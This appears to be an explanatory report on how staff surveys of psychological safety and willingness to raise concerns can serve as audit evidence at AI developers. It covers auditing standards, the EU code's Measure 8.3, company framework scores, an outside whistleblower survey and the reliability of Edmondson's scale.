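# Employee surveys of psychological safety and willingness to raise concerns as audit evidence

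## What is a speak-up survey, and what makes it audit evidence?

A speak-up survey is a questionnaire that asks staff whether they know where to raise a concern at work, whether they would raise it there, whether they have ever done so, and what happened to them afterwards. Employers run these surveys to find teams where people keep quiet. An outside auditor may want the same answers to judge whether an organisation would hear about a danger from its own people in time to act. At a company that develops advanced AI, an employee is likely to be the first to notice that a colleague skipped a safety test or misreported its result.

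### The basic terms

Psychological safety is a team's shared belief that its members can take interpersonal risks, such as admitting an error or disagreeing, without being punished or humiliated. The definition follows Amy Edmondson's *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams* (1999), which also introduced a widely used scale for measuring it. Edmondson argued that people who admit a mistake may look incompetent, and may miss out on promotions, raises or project assignments if the person they disappoint decides on these. In an earlier study of hospital teams, one nurse told her that mistakes with toxic drugs were serious, "so you're never afraid to tell the Nurse Manager". A nurse on another team in the same hospital told her, "You get put on trial!" Psychological safety can therefore differ between teams at the same employer.

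Speak-up climate is a wider idea: staff's shared perception of whether raising concerns is expected, safe and acted on. Whether concerns are acted on matters because people also stay quiet when they think speaking up will change nothing. Edmondson expected team members to reveal errors when they didn't fear rejection and also believed the team could use the information. In her 51 manufacturing teams, confidence in the team's abilities had no association with learning behaviour once she controlled for psychological safety. However, those teams were discussing their own work, and the belief that nothing will change may be a stronger deterrent for an employee who is considering taking a concern above their manager.

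Psychological safety and willingness to raise concerns are beliefs, while employee voice and employee silence are behaviour. Voice means telling someone who can act about a problem or an idea, and silence means holding back a concern one has. An engineer who reports nothing because they have seen nothing wrong is not silent in this sense, and a survey that groups that engineer with a colleague who is too frightened to speak will give misleading results.

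A reporting channel is a formal route for raising a concern, such as a hotline, a designated officer or a board committee. Channel data are the channel's records of how many reports came in, what they were about, how long they took to handle and how they ended. Retaliation is harm done to someone at work because they raised a concern. Dismissal is the obvious form, but a poor performance rating or quiet removal from an interesting project also counts.

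Surveys can be anonymous or confidential, and people who write cover notes often confuse the two. In an anonymous survey, nobody can trace an answer to a person, including the administrator. In a confidential survey, the administrator can trace answers but promises not to disclose who gave them. If every employee receives a personal web link, and the system stores which link produced which answers, the survey is confidential at best, even if the invitation has "anonymous" in its subject line. Respondents to a confidential survey have to trust whoever made the promise. But in an anonymous survey, the auditor cannot ask a respondent who describes something serious for more details.

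### Where a survey fits in an audit of an AI developer

A governance audit of an AI developer examines how the company makes and checks its safety decisions, including who can approve or stop a release, how a warning reaches the board, and whether people follow the written rules. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, distinguish this work from testing a model's behaviour or the technical systems around it. Governance auditors usually rely on interviews, document review and process walkthroughs. Gomez, Buick and colleagues warn that oversight can look sound on paper while failing in practice, as at the credit agency Equifax, which had risk registers and incident policies but left known vulnerabilities unpatched before its 2017 breach. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, say auditors should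 examine a company's safety and security culture, since a habit of cutting corners may come up only in conversations with staff. At the lowest of their four assurance levels, an auditor interviews key staff about structure and reporting lines. At the next level, the auditor interviews people across safety, security, policy and product to compare decisions in practice with decisions on paper.

Interviews are slow, and the company may help choose who is interviewed. In a survey, everyone can be asked the same few questions, but there is no chance to ask follow-up questions.

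### How auditors judge evidence

Audit evidence is information an auditor relies on to reach a conclusion. Financial auditors have the most developed rules on what information deserves that reliance. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) wrote ISA 500, the international standard on audit evidence. Its current British edition is the Financial Reporting Council's *International Standard on Auditing (UK) 500* (2025). For American listed companies, the equivalent is *AS 1105*, from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). Both standards concern financial statements, so they apply to a staff survey only by analogy. The closest fit is the IAASB's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), which covers assurance on other subjects, including a company's governance.

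In August 2026 the IAASB (2026) proposed a revised ISA 500 with stronger requirements for evaluating relevance and reliability. Comments close on 15 December, and the board aims to finalise the text in the last quarter of 2027 (IAASB work plan, 2026), so the existing standard still applies. Separate IAASB amendments (2026) on the use of outside experts would matter to an auditor who hires a survey specialist. They apply to ISAE 3000 engagements that begin on or after 15 December 2026.

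All three standards use the same criteria. Evidence must be appropriate, meaning relevant and reliable, and there must be enough of it.

Relevance is the logical connection between the evidence and what the auditor wants to establish. In the FRC's example, an auditor who suspects that a company has overstated its debts to suppliers can test the debts recorded in the ledger. An auditor who suspects understatement has to look at unpaid invoices, suppliers' statements and later payments instead, because the missing debts are not in the ledger. Similarly, an auditor can learn from a hotline log how the company handled the reports it received. The best reason to survey staff is that the log omits the concerns they kept to themselves.

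The reliability of audit evidence depends on its source, its nature and how the auditor obtained it. Sufficiency is the quantity of evidence. The auditor needs more evidence when the risk is higher and less when the evidence is better, but the PCAOB does not allow auditors to make up for poor quality by collecting more of the same evidence. Nine hundred survey answers are therefore no better than ninety if the question is ambiguous or if employees suspect that their manager will read their answers.

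On reliability the standard-setters offer a rough ranking:

- Evidence from a knowledgeable source outside the company beats evidence from inside it.
- Internal evidence is better when the company has effective controls over how it produces and keeps that evidence.
- Evidence the auditor obtains directly beats evidence obtained indirectly or by inference.
- Documents beat oral accounts, and originals beat copies.

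Direct evidence is preferable in a survey because the company has an interest in the result and many small opportunities to affect it. Someone in the personnel department can leave out contractors, merge an unhappy team with a contented one, drop a question that went badly last year, or pass on only the company-wide average. These choices need not be dishonest, but the auditor can't see them in the slide deck. An auditor who sends out the questionnaire and receives the answers directly removes most of these opportunities.

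An auditor who relies on the company's own survey can use the PCAOB's rules for company-produced information as a guide. This means testing whether the data are accurate and complete, or testing the controls that make them so, and checking that they are detailed enough for the purpose. A company-wide average usually would not be detailed enough. A survey vendor's involvement helps less than it may seem to. Under a newer PCAOB paragraph, an auditor who receives outside information through the company must find out where it came from and how the company processed it, then test whether the company modified it or test the controls over its handling. The paragraph applies to fiscal years beginning on or after 15 December 2025, according to WICPA's *PCAOB publishes guidance related to audit evidence amendments* (2025). A vendor commissioned by management is also closer to what the FRC calls a management's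 expert, whose objectivity the auditor has to evaluate, than to a disinterested third party.

Even when the auditor runs the survey and obtains the answers directly, they are only accounts of what happened or predictions of what people would do. Under auditing standards, a survey is a form of inquiry, which means asking knowledgeable people for information, orally or in writing. The PCAOB holds that asking company personnel is never enough on its own to support a conclusion that a control works, and a reporting channel is a control in roughly this sense. The survey therefore needs other evidence to support it. The IAASB observes that consistent evidence of different kinds ordinarily gives more assurance than the same items considered individually. When two sources conflict, the auditor must do further work to resolve the conflict.

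The ranking has exceptions, and speak-up surveys fall under one of them. An independent outsider who knows nothing about the matter is not a reliable source, and hardly anyone outside a company knows whether its engineers are afraid of their director. Staff are the most relevant source on their own fears, but they have reasons not to answer candidly. The PCAOB's *Evaluating Relevance and Reliability of Audit Evidence Obtained From External Sources* accepts that the more relevant information may not be the most reliable, and suggests obtaining additional evidence.

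According to the IAASB, conclusions about a process ordinarily cover only the period the auditor examined, so a survey taken in March is weak support for a statement about December, especially if the company has reorganised in between. The IAASB also says that missing information can be evidence, so if management refuses to let the auditor survey staff, or hands over last year's results but not this year's, the auditor should take that into account.

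### Four claims that a survey might support

An auditor needs to break the claim "Our people feel free to speak up" into at least four claims, because each needs its own question, and the records that could confirm or refute one are mostly useless for testing the others. Financial auditors make the same kind of separation, because evidence that inventory exists does not establish what it is worth.

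| Claim | Sample question | What could corroborate it |
|---|---|---|
| Staff know the channels | "If your manager dismissed a serious safety concern, where else could you take it? Name every route you know." | The written policy, training records, a test message sent through each channel |
| Staff feel able to use them | "I could report a serious safety problem to the board without harming my career here." (agree to disagree) | Interviews away from the workplace, exit interviews, confidentiality and severance terms |
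| Staff who had concerns raised them | "In the past 12 months, did you see what you believed was a serious safety problem? If so, whom did you tell?" | Channel data, managers' records, incident reviews that trace who knew what and when |
| Staff who raised concerns suffered no punishment | To those who told someone: "Did your pay, role, projects or treatment get worse afterwards, in a way you think was a response?" | Ratings, pay, promotions and departures of people who reported, against those of similar colleagues |

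The question about reporting channels requires employees to name them, because most will tick "yes" if asked whether they know how to report a concern, and some of them will be wrong. It has right answers, unlike the career question, which is about what employees expect. No document can show that staff feel safe, though a severance agreement that forbids criticism of the company may explain why they do not.

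The two remaining claims concern events, and only some employees can report on them. Suppose a company has 1,000 staff and all of them answer the survey. Sixty saw a serious problem during the year. The headline figure is that 700, or 70 per cent, agree they could report a problem safely, but at least 640 of those 700 had no serious problem to report. Of the 60 who did, 36 (60 per cent) kept quiet and 24 told someone, and 6 of those 24 (a quarter) suffered for it.

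Now suppose the company had dismissed those six people before the survey went out. They would not receive the questionnaire, so the results would show 54 people who saw a problem, 18 who reported it and no retaliation. A survey of current staff misses dismissal, the worst form of retaliation, so an auditor interested in retaliation needs a list of leavers as well as a list of staff.

### Improving a team and judging a company

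Most questions of this kind come from research or from efforts to help teams work better. In developmental use, a team leader receives the team's results, discusses them with the members and tries to change something. A low score is useful because it shows the team where to start, and it does little harm to anyone. A low score has more serious consequences in audit use, because the results inform a conclusion about the company that may reach its board, a regulator, customers or investors. Signatories to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, for instance, must assign responsibility for assurance over how they manage systemic risk.

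Employees may answer a survey differently if they know an auditor will see the results. Staff who own shares in the company or believe in its mission may not want to give critics a bad number. Others will worry that their answers are more likely to be traced back to them if more people see them. But an employee who has lost an internal argument may see the auditor as the first outsider with any leverage, and give harsher answers as a result. It is hard to predict which effect will be stronger at a given company, so an auditor should not assume that the bias always makes the company look better.

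The change is more one-sided for managers. A manager whose bonus or company's standing depends on the team's score can raise it by listening to people, but it is quicker to remind the team before the survey how much depends on it, schedule it just after the bonus round, or argue that the unhappy contractors don't count as staff. Auditors face a mild version of this problem whenever they watch people work, and the PCAOB cautions that people may carry out a procedure differently when observed. For similar reasons, Brundage and colleagues want audit criteria protected against gaming. For a survey, that might mean varying some of the questions from year to year and giving managers no say in when it runs or who receives it.

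An auditor could instead use the developmental surveys a company already holds, and those answers may well be franker because staff gave them with no audit in mind. But the surveys are company-produced, they rarely separate the four claims, and staff may have answered on the understanding that only their own team would see the results. If the company hands the answers over anyway, it breaks that understanding, and staff will answer the next survey knowing who might read it.

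## Do any rules or AI companies call for such surveys?

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI (models that can do many different kinds of task) mentions staff surveys about raising concerns, but only as one example of how a company might show that its risk culture is healthy. The EU's AI Act places legal duties on the companies that provide these models, and the code describes one way to meet them. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, independent experts prepared the code and signing it is voluntary. The final text came out on 10 July 2025. Surveys appear in its chapter on safety and security, which applies only to the few companies whose models are advanced enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

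### Measure 8.3 of the EU code

Measure 8.3 of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) commits signatories to promoting "a healthy risk culture" and taking appropriate measures to ensure that the people responsible for managing systemic risk approach it in a reasoned and balanced way. It gives seven examples of indicators of such a culture. One is that "anonymous surveys find that staff are comfortable raising concerns about systemic risks", know the channels for doing so, and understand the company's safety framework, the document that describes how it assesses and limits these risks. Another is that staff actively use the internal reporting channels and the company acts appropriately on what they report. The others are clear communication from leaders, room to challenge decisions, incentives that discourage excessive risk-taking, a yearly reminder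 of the whistleblower policy, and no retaliation.

The survey example therefore covers whether staff know the channels and whether they feel able to use them, which are two of the four claims an auditor needs to separate. The example about channel use is relevant to whether staff with concerns actually raised them. The retaliation example covers only people who provide information about systemic risks to the authorities, so it excludes an engineer who complained only to their own director and then lost an interesting project. None of the seven examples involves asking people who spoke up whether they suffered for it.

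A signatory could keep to the code without surveying its staff. Measure 8.3 requires signatories to promote a healthy culture, but surveys are only one of the examples it joins with "and/or". By contrast, Measure 8.2 says the allocation of resources "will include" staff, money, information and computing power, and the code's glossary defines "including" as introducing the minimum required. Following the whole code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act, and a company that hasn't signed can demonstrate compliance by other means.

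The example still matters because signatories must keep track of their measures for limiting systemic risk so that they can show the Commission's AI Office, on request, that they follow the chapter. The glossary's definition of these measures includes governance measures, including those under Measure 8.3. A company therefore needs an answer if the AI Office asks about its risk culture, and a good anonymous survey is one that the drafters have already named. The company's framework must also describe at a high level how the company follows the chapter. An outline of such a framework by METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has a separate section on risk culture.

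The example could also become harder to ignore if most large developers ran speak-up surveys. Under the glossary, "appropriate" measures may draw on best practice, which means whatever developers of these models accept as working best at the time, so a developer that refused to run the surveys would have to give a stronger justification.

The text leaves almost everything about the survey itself to the company:

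- There is no set question, and no share of staff who must be comfortable.
- There is no minimum response rate and no schedule.
- The company may run the survey itself or hire someone to do it.
- The glossary has no entry for "anonymous", "survey" or "staff", so a company can decide whether contractors count.
- The company has to publish summaries of its framework and of its reports on individual models where these are needed to manage systemic risk, but it has no duty to publish survey results.

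Read strictly, "anonymous" also rules out a survey that is only confidential. An anonymous survey doesn't allow follow-up questions, but the staff interviews that Brundage and colleagues propose could.

A bigger weakness is that the example describes a favourable result. A company can present a survey as a sign of a healthy culture if it finds that staff are comfortable, but withhold it and cite the annual policy reminder instead if it finds that they are frightened. An auditor who receives a good result under Measure 8.3 should therefore ask for every survey the company ran in the period, including any it stopped early.

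### Who has signed, and who enforces it

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI appear on the European Commission's list of signatories to the code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains Measure 8.3. Meta refused to sign, claiming that the code restricts innovation (Kroet, 2025). The Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai are not on the list.

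The Commission gained its powers to enforce these parts of the Act on 2 August 2026. The AI Office can now request documents, obtain access to models, require corrective measures, and fine a company up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), by the law firm WSGR. The fines are for breaching the Act, and failing to run a survey is not in itself a breach. The Commission describes technical compliance dialogues with developers as "a first tool of choice". If the AI Office presses a company about its surveys, it will probably do so in private, and outsiders may not find out. The Commission's public page on the code has no advice on how to word or run a survey.

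American state laws focus on the reporting channel. California's SB 53 and Illinois's SB 315 require developers to give certain employees an anonymous internal channel for raising concerns about catastrophic risk, and to send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) describes both provisions. A developer could comply by running the channel well, even if hardly any employees trusted it enough to use it.

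### What developers' own frameworks contain

A company could also commit to surveys voluntarily, and its published safety framework would be a sensible place to do so. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in aviation, nuclear power and other hazardous industries. The criteria included risk culture and speak-up culture. Overall scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic.

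Eight of the twelve companies scored 10 per cent or less on risk culture. Nvidia scored highest, at 75 per cent, for building awareness of risk into engineers' daily work, running safety drills, and interviewing engineering teams about early warning signs. These interviews cover staff's worries about technical hazards, but not whether staff feel free to report them.

xAI scored 50 per cent, and its framework is the source of the one employee survey that Stelling and colleagues quote. The company may survey employees "for their views and projections of important future developments in AI". This is a survey about AI progress. It might help xAI to prepare for new capabilities, but an employee's forecast of when models will automate research tells an auditor nothing about whether that employee would report a skipped safety test. The commitment is also only to the possibility of a survey.

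Scores for speak-up culture varied more. Anthropic and G42, a company based in the United Arab Emirates, received 90 per cent, Microsoft and xAI 75 per cent, and OpenAI 25 per cent. Most of the rest scored 10 per cent or less. Anthropic earned its score by promising in writing that staff can anonymously report suspected breaches to the officer in charge of its framework, that a policy will protect them from retaliation, and that reports about that officer can go to the board. It also promised not to impose non-disparagement terms, which forbid criticism of the company, in a way that could stop people from raising safety concerns publicly.

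These promises are useful, but a company can score 90 per cent even if no employee believes them. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that documented commitments may not match practice. A score can also understate what a company does, since it may survey its staff every quarter and never mention this in its framework. Seven of the twelve frameworks scored zero for involving internal auditors, who might have checked whether staff knew about the promises and trusted them.

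### A benchmark of 70 per cent

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, gives much more specific guidance than the EU code. Its index grades nine AI companies on 37 indicators, one of which is reporting culture and whistleblowing track record. The best-practice guidance for that indicator includes at least one anonymised psychological-safety survey in which at least 70 per cent of staff agree that "I can raise safety concerns without fear". It also lists no credible retaliation cases in the past 24 months, few leaks, and leaders who publicly praise internal critics.

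An auditor would have to settle several questions before using the 70 per cent figure. The institute gives no reason for choosing 70 rather than 60 or 90. "Anonymised" usually means that someone removed the names after collecting the answers, which would make the survey confidential rather than anonymous. It is also unclear how to count people who don't respond. If 500 of a company's 1,000 staff answer and 400 of them agree, the company could report 80 per cent agreement among respondents, even though only 40 per cent of its staff have said they can raise concerns without fear.

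More importantly, employees who agree with this statement are only reporting an expectation. The imaginary company in the previous section would narrowly meet the benchmark, even though most of its staff who saw a serious problem kept quiet. The institute's separate condition about retaliation cases might account for the people who suffered for speaking up, but only if their cases became known.

The institute had no survey results to compare with its benchmark. Its evidence on reporting culture comes from sources such as news reports, lawsuits, leaked documents and the terms of departure agreements, and it cites no staff survey for any of the nine companies. It also sends the companies a questionnaire. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025) shows the answers to its 16 whistleblowing questions from the previous edition, on topics such as who oversees reports,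 whom the policy protects, how quickly investigators respond and which forms of retaliation the company forbids. None of the questions is about staff surveys, so a company with excellent results was not prompted to mention them. Adding a question about surveys would be an easy improvement.

The July 2026 index also scores companies on whether they measure how well their whistleblowing systems work, including retaliation incidents and the satisfaction of people who made reports. All nine scored zero out of ten. The institute gives zero whenever it has no information, so some companies may be measuring these things privately, but the scores suggest that little of this was public when the institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026. The index's highest level of transparency includes publishing figures on employees' awareness of the system and trust in it. Companies can clearly publish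 related data, since the institute names Microsoft, Volkswagen and Siemens among large companies that are open about their systems, in some cases with annual whistleblowing statistics.

Without survey results, outside assessors have to rely heavily on documents, and their conclusions depend on which documents they read. Stelling and colleagues gave xAI 75 per cent for speak-up culture, crediting its framework's commitment to whistleblower protections. The Future of Life Institute checked 29 details of each company's policy, including reporting channels, investigations and protection from retaliation, and gave xAI an average of 1.0 out of 10. Stelling and colleagues found no commitment against retaliation in OpenAI's framework, but the institute gave full marks to the anti-retaliation terms in the company's separate policy on raising concerns. Anthropic had the highest average for policy quality,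 at 5.7, ahead of Google at 5.6, OpenAI at 5.4 and Meta at 4.7.

A good policy is also weak evidence of how a company treats people. The institute's reviewers found that the whistleblowing records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba did not match their policies. Meta, for example, has enforced a non-disparagement agreement against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director who wrote a memoir about the company. The institute found no public reports of whistleblowers or retaliation at DeepSeek, Z.ai or Mistral. Some reviewers noted the clean record, while others thought there was little to evaluate. Press coverage can look the same whether nothing has gone wrong at a company or everyone there is too frightened to speak. A well-designed staff survey is one of the few ways to tell the difference.

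### A survey from outside the companies

Because companies disclose so little, the nonprofit AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) has approached their staff directly. It supports people at AI companies who want to report risks. It has also campaigned for companies to publish their whistleblowing policies and then report on how well their whistleblowing systems work. According to the post *Call on AI Companies*, five of the six companies it targeted did not publish a policy when the campaign began.

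AIWI had already heard from current and former insiders that many employees did not know, understand or trust their company's reporting system. One interviewee felt uncomfortable even asking about the procedures. Another, quoted in *Call on AI Companies*, expected the use of official channels to lead to "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination", which is a good reason for surveys to ask about more than dismissal. But a few quotations can't show how common such fears are, and people who agree to talk to a whistleblowing charity may be unusually worried.

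AIWI developed its 2026 survey with Coventry University, whose ethics board approved it. Any employee of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic or Meta can take part. The core survey takes about five minutes, and an optional extension takes about ten. The questions cover what concerns people might raise, what stops them, how companies evaluate concerns, and which channels exist. Every question is optional, including the one about the respondent's employer. AIWI plans to publish a report, but its survey page has no results yet.

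The eligibility rule excludes former employees, so the survey will miss dismissals, just as a company's own survey of current staff would.

An outsider with no staff list also has to work out whether respondents are real employees. AIWI relies on four checks:

- It recruits through routes that give a first indication of who someone is and where they work.
- It looks for odd patterns in how people complete and move through the survey.
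- It includes trivia questions that only people inside these companies should be able to answer.
- It removes responses whose details conflict in ways that suggest bad faith.

These checks should filter out casual pranksters. They would be less effective against a former employee with a grudge or a loyal manager who wanted the company to look good, since both could answer the trivia questions. AIWI tries to reduce the temptation to make a company look good by promising not to compare or rank companies. It also promises not to use cookies or track IP addresses, which protects respondents but makes it harder to notice if the same person answers twice.

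Checking identities can also undermine trust. AIWI promises "no metadata collection" on its page, but also says its checks include monitoring metadata on survey completion. It may mean different kinds of data, such as IP addresses in the promise and completion times in the checks, but a nervous engineer cannot be sure. An auditor who runs a similar survey should say exactly what the software records.

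The survey is independent of the companies but not of the other evidence in this field. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) supported the Future of Life Institute's research on whistleblowing policies. According to AIWI's *AI Companies*, the institute and Dimitrios Kafteranis of Coventry University support AIWI's campaign. None of this suggests that anyone has distorted the findings, but the groups may share assumptions and contacts, so agreement between the index and the survey would count for less than agreement between two unconnected groups.

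### What an opt-in survey can show

AIWI's survey is opt-in and has no list of invitees, so nobody can say how many people did not answer, or how those who took part differ from those who never heard about it or chose not to answer. In a survey of a whole company, everyone on a list receives an invitation, so the auditor knows how many people did not answer.

Suppose an opt-in survey of a company's 2,000 staff gets 60 responses, and 45 of them report a fear of retaliation. If all 60 are genuine and each came from a different person, at least 45 people at the company say they are afraid. The other 1,940 gave no answer, so the true number could be anywhere from 45 to 1,985, or about 2 to 99 per cent of the company, and it would be wrong to report that 75 per cent of the staff are afraid.

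Pollsters often try to correct an unbalanced sample by giving more weight to underrepresented groups. That would be difficult here, because people can leave out their employer and any other detail about themselves. Weighting also can't correct the bias that arises when people's reasons for taking part are related to what the survey measures. People with a bad experience may be keener to answer a whistleblowing charity, which would exaggerate the problem, but the most frightened may avoid the survey, which would understate it.

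Opt-in answers are more useful for finding out what kinds of problem exist. If a dozen genuine employees of one company independently describe the same obstacle, such as a director who sees every report before the investigators do, the auditor has a specific claim to check, and it hardly matters that the sample is unrepresentative. The answers can also improve the questions in a later survey of the whole company. A favourable opt-in result is much less useful to an auditor, because the answers of thirty contented volunteers are very weak evidence about the colleagues who didn't respond. Because AIWI does not intend to compare companies, its report may describe problems across the industry without showing which exist at the company under audit.

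## What do psychological safety scales measure, and how well?

Many people who survey an AI developer's staff will start with the scale that Edmondson published in 1999. It is still the most common choice. In *Meta-Analysis and Systematic Review of the Measures of Psychological Safety*, Liu, Ein and colleagues (2024) reviewed 217 studies and found her scale, in its original or a modified form, in 130 of their 238 samples. The scale is a reasonable measure of whether members of a team feel safe with one another. But Edmondson did not design it to show whether a company would hear about a dangerous model from its own staff, and its scores are weak evidence on that.

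### The seven items

Edmondson developed the scale at a manufacturer of office furniture with about 5,000 employees. She observed eight team meetings and held 17 interviews there, then wrote items partly from what people had told her. Respondents rate how accurately each statement describes their team, from 1 ("very inaccurate") to 7 ("very accurate"). Paraphrased, except for the fourth, the statements are:

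1. Mistakes often count against the person who made them. (reversed)
2. Members can raise problems and difficult issues.
3. People sometimes reject others for being different. (reversed)
4. "It is safe to take a risk on this team."
5. It is hard to ask other members for help. (reversed)
6. Nobody would deliberately undermine my efforts.
7. My teammates value and use my particular skills and talents.

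Edmondson mixed positive and negative items to limit the effect of people who give the same answer to everything. Agreeing with a negative item indicates low psychological safety, so the analyst reverses the score by subtracting the answer from 8 before averaging. An employee who feels completely safe would mark 7 for the four positive items and 1 for the three negative ones, which gives an average of 7. If the same employee hurries and marks 7 for every item, the average is only 4.4. The reversed items therefore prevent a habit of agreeing from producing a perfect score, but they also make a careless respondent appear to feel moderately unsafe.

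### What Edmondson found in 51 teams

Edmondson surveyed 496 people in 53 teams and got answers from 427 people in 51 teams. The average team score was 5.25 out of 7. Members of the same team gave similar answers, as they should if safety is a shared belief. She also sent a short questionnaire to two or three managers outside each team who received its work, and 135 of 150 replied.

Her main interest was learning behaviour, which includes asking for feedback, discussing errors and trying new methods. Safety and learning behaviour correlated at .80 when team members rated both. (A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship, and 1 means that the two rise together perfectly.) When outside managers rated the learning behaviour, the correlation was .60. Managers don't see everything a team does, which may explain some of the difference. But a contented team may also give itself high marks on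 every question, so the lower figure is the better guide for an auditor.

Edmondson expected psychological safety to improve team performance by encouraging learning, and her results were consistent with this. Safer teams reported more learning behaviour, and teams that reported more learning behaviour received better performance ratings from outside managers. When she used safety and learning together to predict performance, the coefficient for safety fell from .67 to .25 and was no longer statistically significant, while learning remained significant.

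The data came from a single point in time, so they can't establish whether feeling safe came before taking risks. Edmondson acknowledged that the influence could run both ways, since people who take a risk and go unpunished will feel safer next time. The study covered only 51 teams, all from one company. The company took part to get feedback on its teams, so the survey was developmental, not an audit.

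The outcomes are also not closely related to an auditor's concerns. The managers judged whether a team met its customers' expectations and did excellent work, but not whether anyone on the team had known about a danger and reported it.

### Do the items give consistent scores?

Reliability is the consistency of a score. The usual statistic is Cronbach's alpha, which shows how closely the answers to a scale's items go together. If a scale has *k* items with an average correlation of *r* between them, and the items vary by similar amounts, then

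alpha = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

The correlations between Edmondson's seven items range from .28 to .56 and average about .40. This gives an alpha of .82, the figure she reported. Researchers usually want at least .70. Alpha also increases with the number of items, so a high alpha can come from asking much the same question many times. Four items with the same average correlation would give only .72, and fourteen would give .90.

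Most scales do well by this standard. Liu and colleagues compared five and found average alphas between .77 and .84, with .80 for Edmondson's. But alpha doesn't measure whether a person would give similar answers a few weeks later. Only six of the 217 studies reported reliability over time, with correlations from .27 to .98 and an average of .66. *Psychological Safety*, a meta-analysis of 117 studies by Frazier, Fainshmidt and colleagues (2017), mentions a study in which two measurements six weeks apart correlated at only .27.

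A low test-retest correlation may mean either that the scale is unstable or that people's sense of safety really changed, for example because a new director arrived. A fall in scores between March and June is ambiguous in the same way, so an auditor should ask what happened in between before drawing a conclusion.

### What goes wrong in translation

Reliability can drop sharply when researchers use the scale in another language or workplace. *Predictors of patient safety competency among emergency nurses in Iran* reports an alpha of .57 for the Persian version, although an earlier test had found .81. A Hebrew translation had an alpha of .65 in *Double Shield*, a study of employees in wartime.

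Factor analysis can help find the cause by estimating how many underlying attitudes, called factors, are needed to explain which answers go together. It also gives each item a loading, which measures how strongly the item is connected to a factor. If Edmondson's scale measures one belief, all seven items should have clearly positive loadings on one factor after reverse scoring.

*The relationship between psychological safety, patient safety culture, and work engagement* found that a one-factor model fitted answers to a seven-item psychological safety scale poorly at a Japanese university hospital. The model's error measure (RMSEA) was .112, and researchers usually want .08 or less. The item about mistakes had a negative loading, so staff who otherwise seemed to feel safe tended to score as unsafe on it. Without that item, the other six had an alpha of .84. The study suggests that the item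 may work differently in hierarchical hospitals. An analyst who gets such a result should also check for more ordinary explanations, such as a poor translation or a failure to reverse the item's scores.

In *Secure Base Leadership, Organizational Dehumanization, and Psychological Safety Among Intensive Care Nurses*, a different item performed poorly among Spanish-speaking nurses. The statement that no one would undermine the respondent's efforts had a loading of −.28. It is a positive item, but it contains "no one" and "undermines", and people tend to read it as negative. Removing it raised alpha from .65 to .76.

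Each of these repairs is sensible, but together they leave two different six-item scales whose scores cannot be compared with each other. This is a problem of measurement invariance. A scale is invariant across two groups if people who feel equally safe get the same score in either group. To test this, an analyst fits one factor model to both groups, then checks whether it still fits when the loadings must be equal, and again when the items' baseline levels must also be equal. If the last check fails, a gap in scores between the London and Tokyo offices may only show that staff read the questions differently.

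The same doubt applies to research across countries. Frazier and colleagues found that safety correlated at .78 with task performance in countries where people tend to avoid uncertainty, and at .29 elsewhere. Safety may matter more in those countries, or people there may interpret or answer the questions differently. The higher figure also comes from only four samples. *Psychological Safety*, a systematic review of 62 studies by Newman, Donohue and Eva (2017), identified cross-cultural research as a significant gap.

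### Short forms, altered versions and high averages

A busy company may prefer a shorter scale, and a short one can work well statistically. *Do trained nurses feel more psychologically safe?* used four items in German, which fitted a one-factor model closely (RMSEA .052) and had an alpha of .76. An auditor should still check which items remain, because a version without the statement about raising problems would lose the only item that comes close to an auditor's question.

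A scale's name doesn't reliably show which items it contains. *The impact of team psychological safety, occupational coping efficacy, and job satisfaction* credits Edmondson with a scale of 16 items in four groups. An Italian version in *The Relationship Between Well-Being and MountainTherapy in Practitioners of Mental Health Departments* has seven items, but one of them, "I feel free to be completely myself at work", is not on her 1999 list. If a company says it uses "the Edmondson scale", the auditor should ask for the exact wording in every language.

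Auditors also need to know the response scale to interpret an average score. In *Safety First*, Reich, Wolfe and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,257 employees of a consulting firm with 11 items based on Edmondson's work and found an average score of 3.91. The paper describes the scale as seven-point in its method but five-point in the note to its results. A score of 3.91 is well above the midpoint of a five-point scale (3) but slightly below that of a seven-point scale (4).

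If the five-point version is correct, many answers were near the top of the scale. When answers bunch there, which is called a ceiling effect, the scale can no longer distinguish a good team from a very good one. Reich and colleagues name ceiling effects and social desirability bias, the tendency to give the answer that looks good or is safe to give, as common reasons for lopsided answers in surveys of this type. Their average scores also hardly varied by rank, from 3.89 for managers to 4.00 for directors. Teams at the firm could still have differed in how safe they were, because each rank contains people from many teams.

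### Is it really psychological safety?

Construct validity is how well a scale measures the concept it is named after. Edmondson's analysis cleanly separated safety from learning behaviour, but she wrote that the items overlapped with related ideas, especially trust, and that her data "could not conclusively differentiate" them. Later researchers have used the scale far more often than they have tested it. According to Liu and colleagues, 85 per cent of the studies in their review did no validation work.

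One way to judge construct validity is to check which other measures the scores correlate with. Frazier and colleagues combined 136 samples covering more than 22,000 individuals and nearly 5,000 groups. They corrected the correlations for unreliability, which makes the reported values somewhat larger than the correlations in the original data.

| What researchers compared with individuals' psychological safety | Corrected correlation |
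|---|---|
| Learning behaviour | .62 |
| Information sharing | .52 |
| Task performance | .43 |
| Voice | .31 |
| Creativity | .13 |

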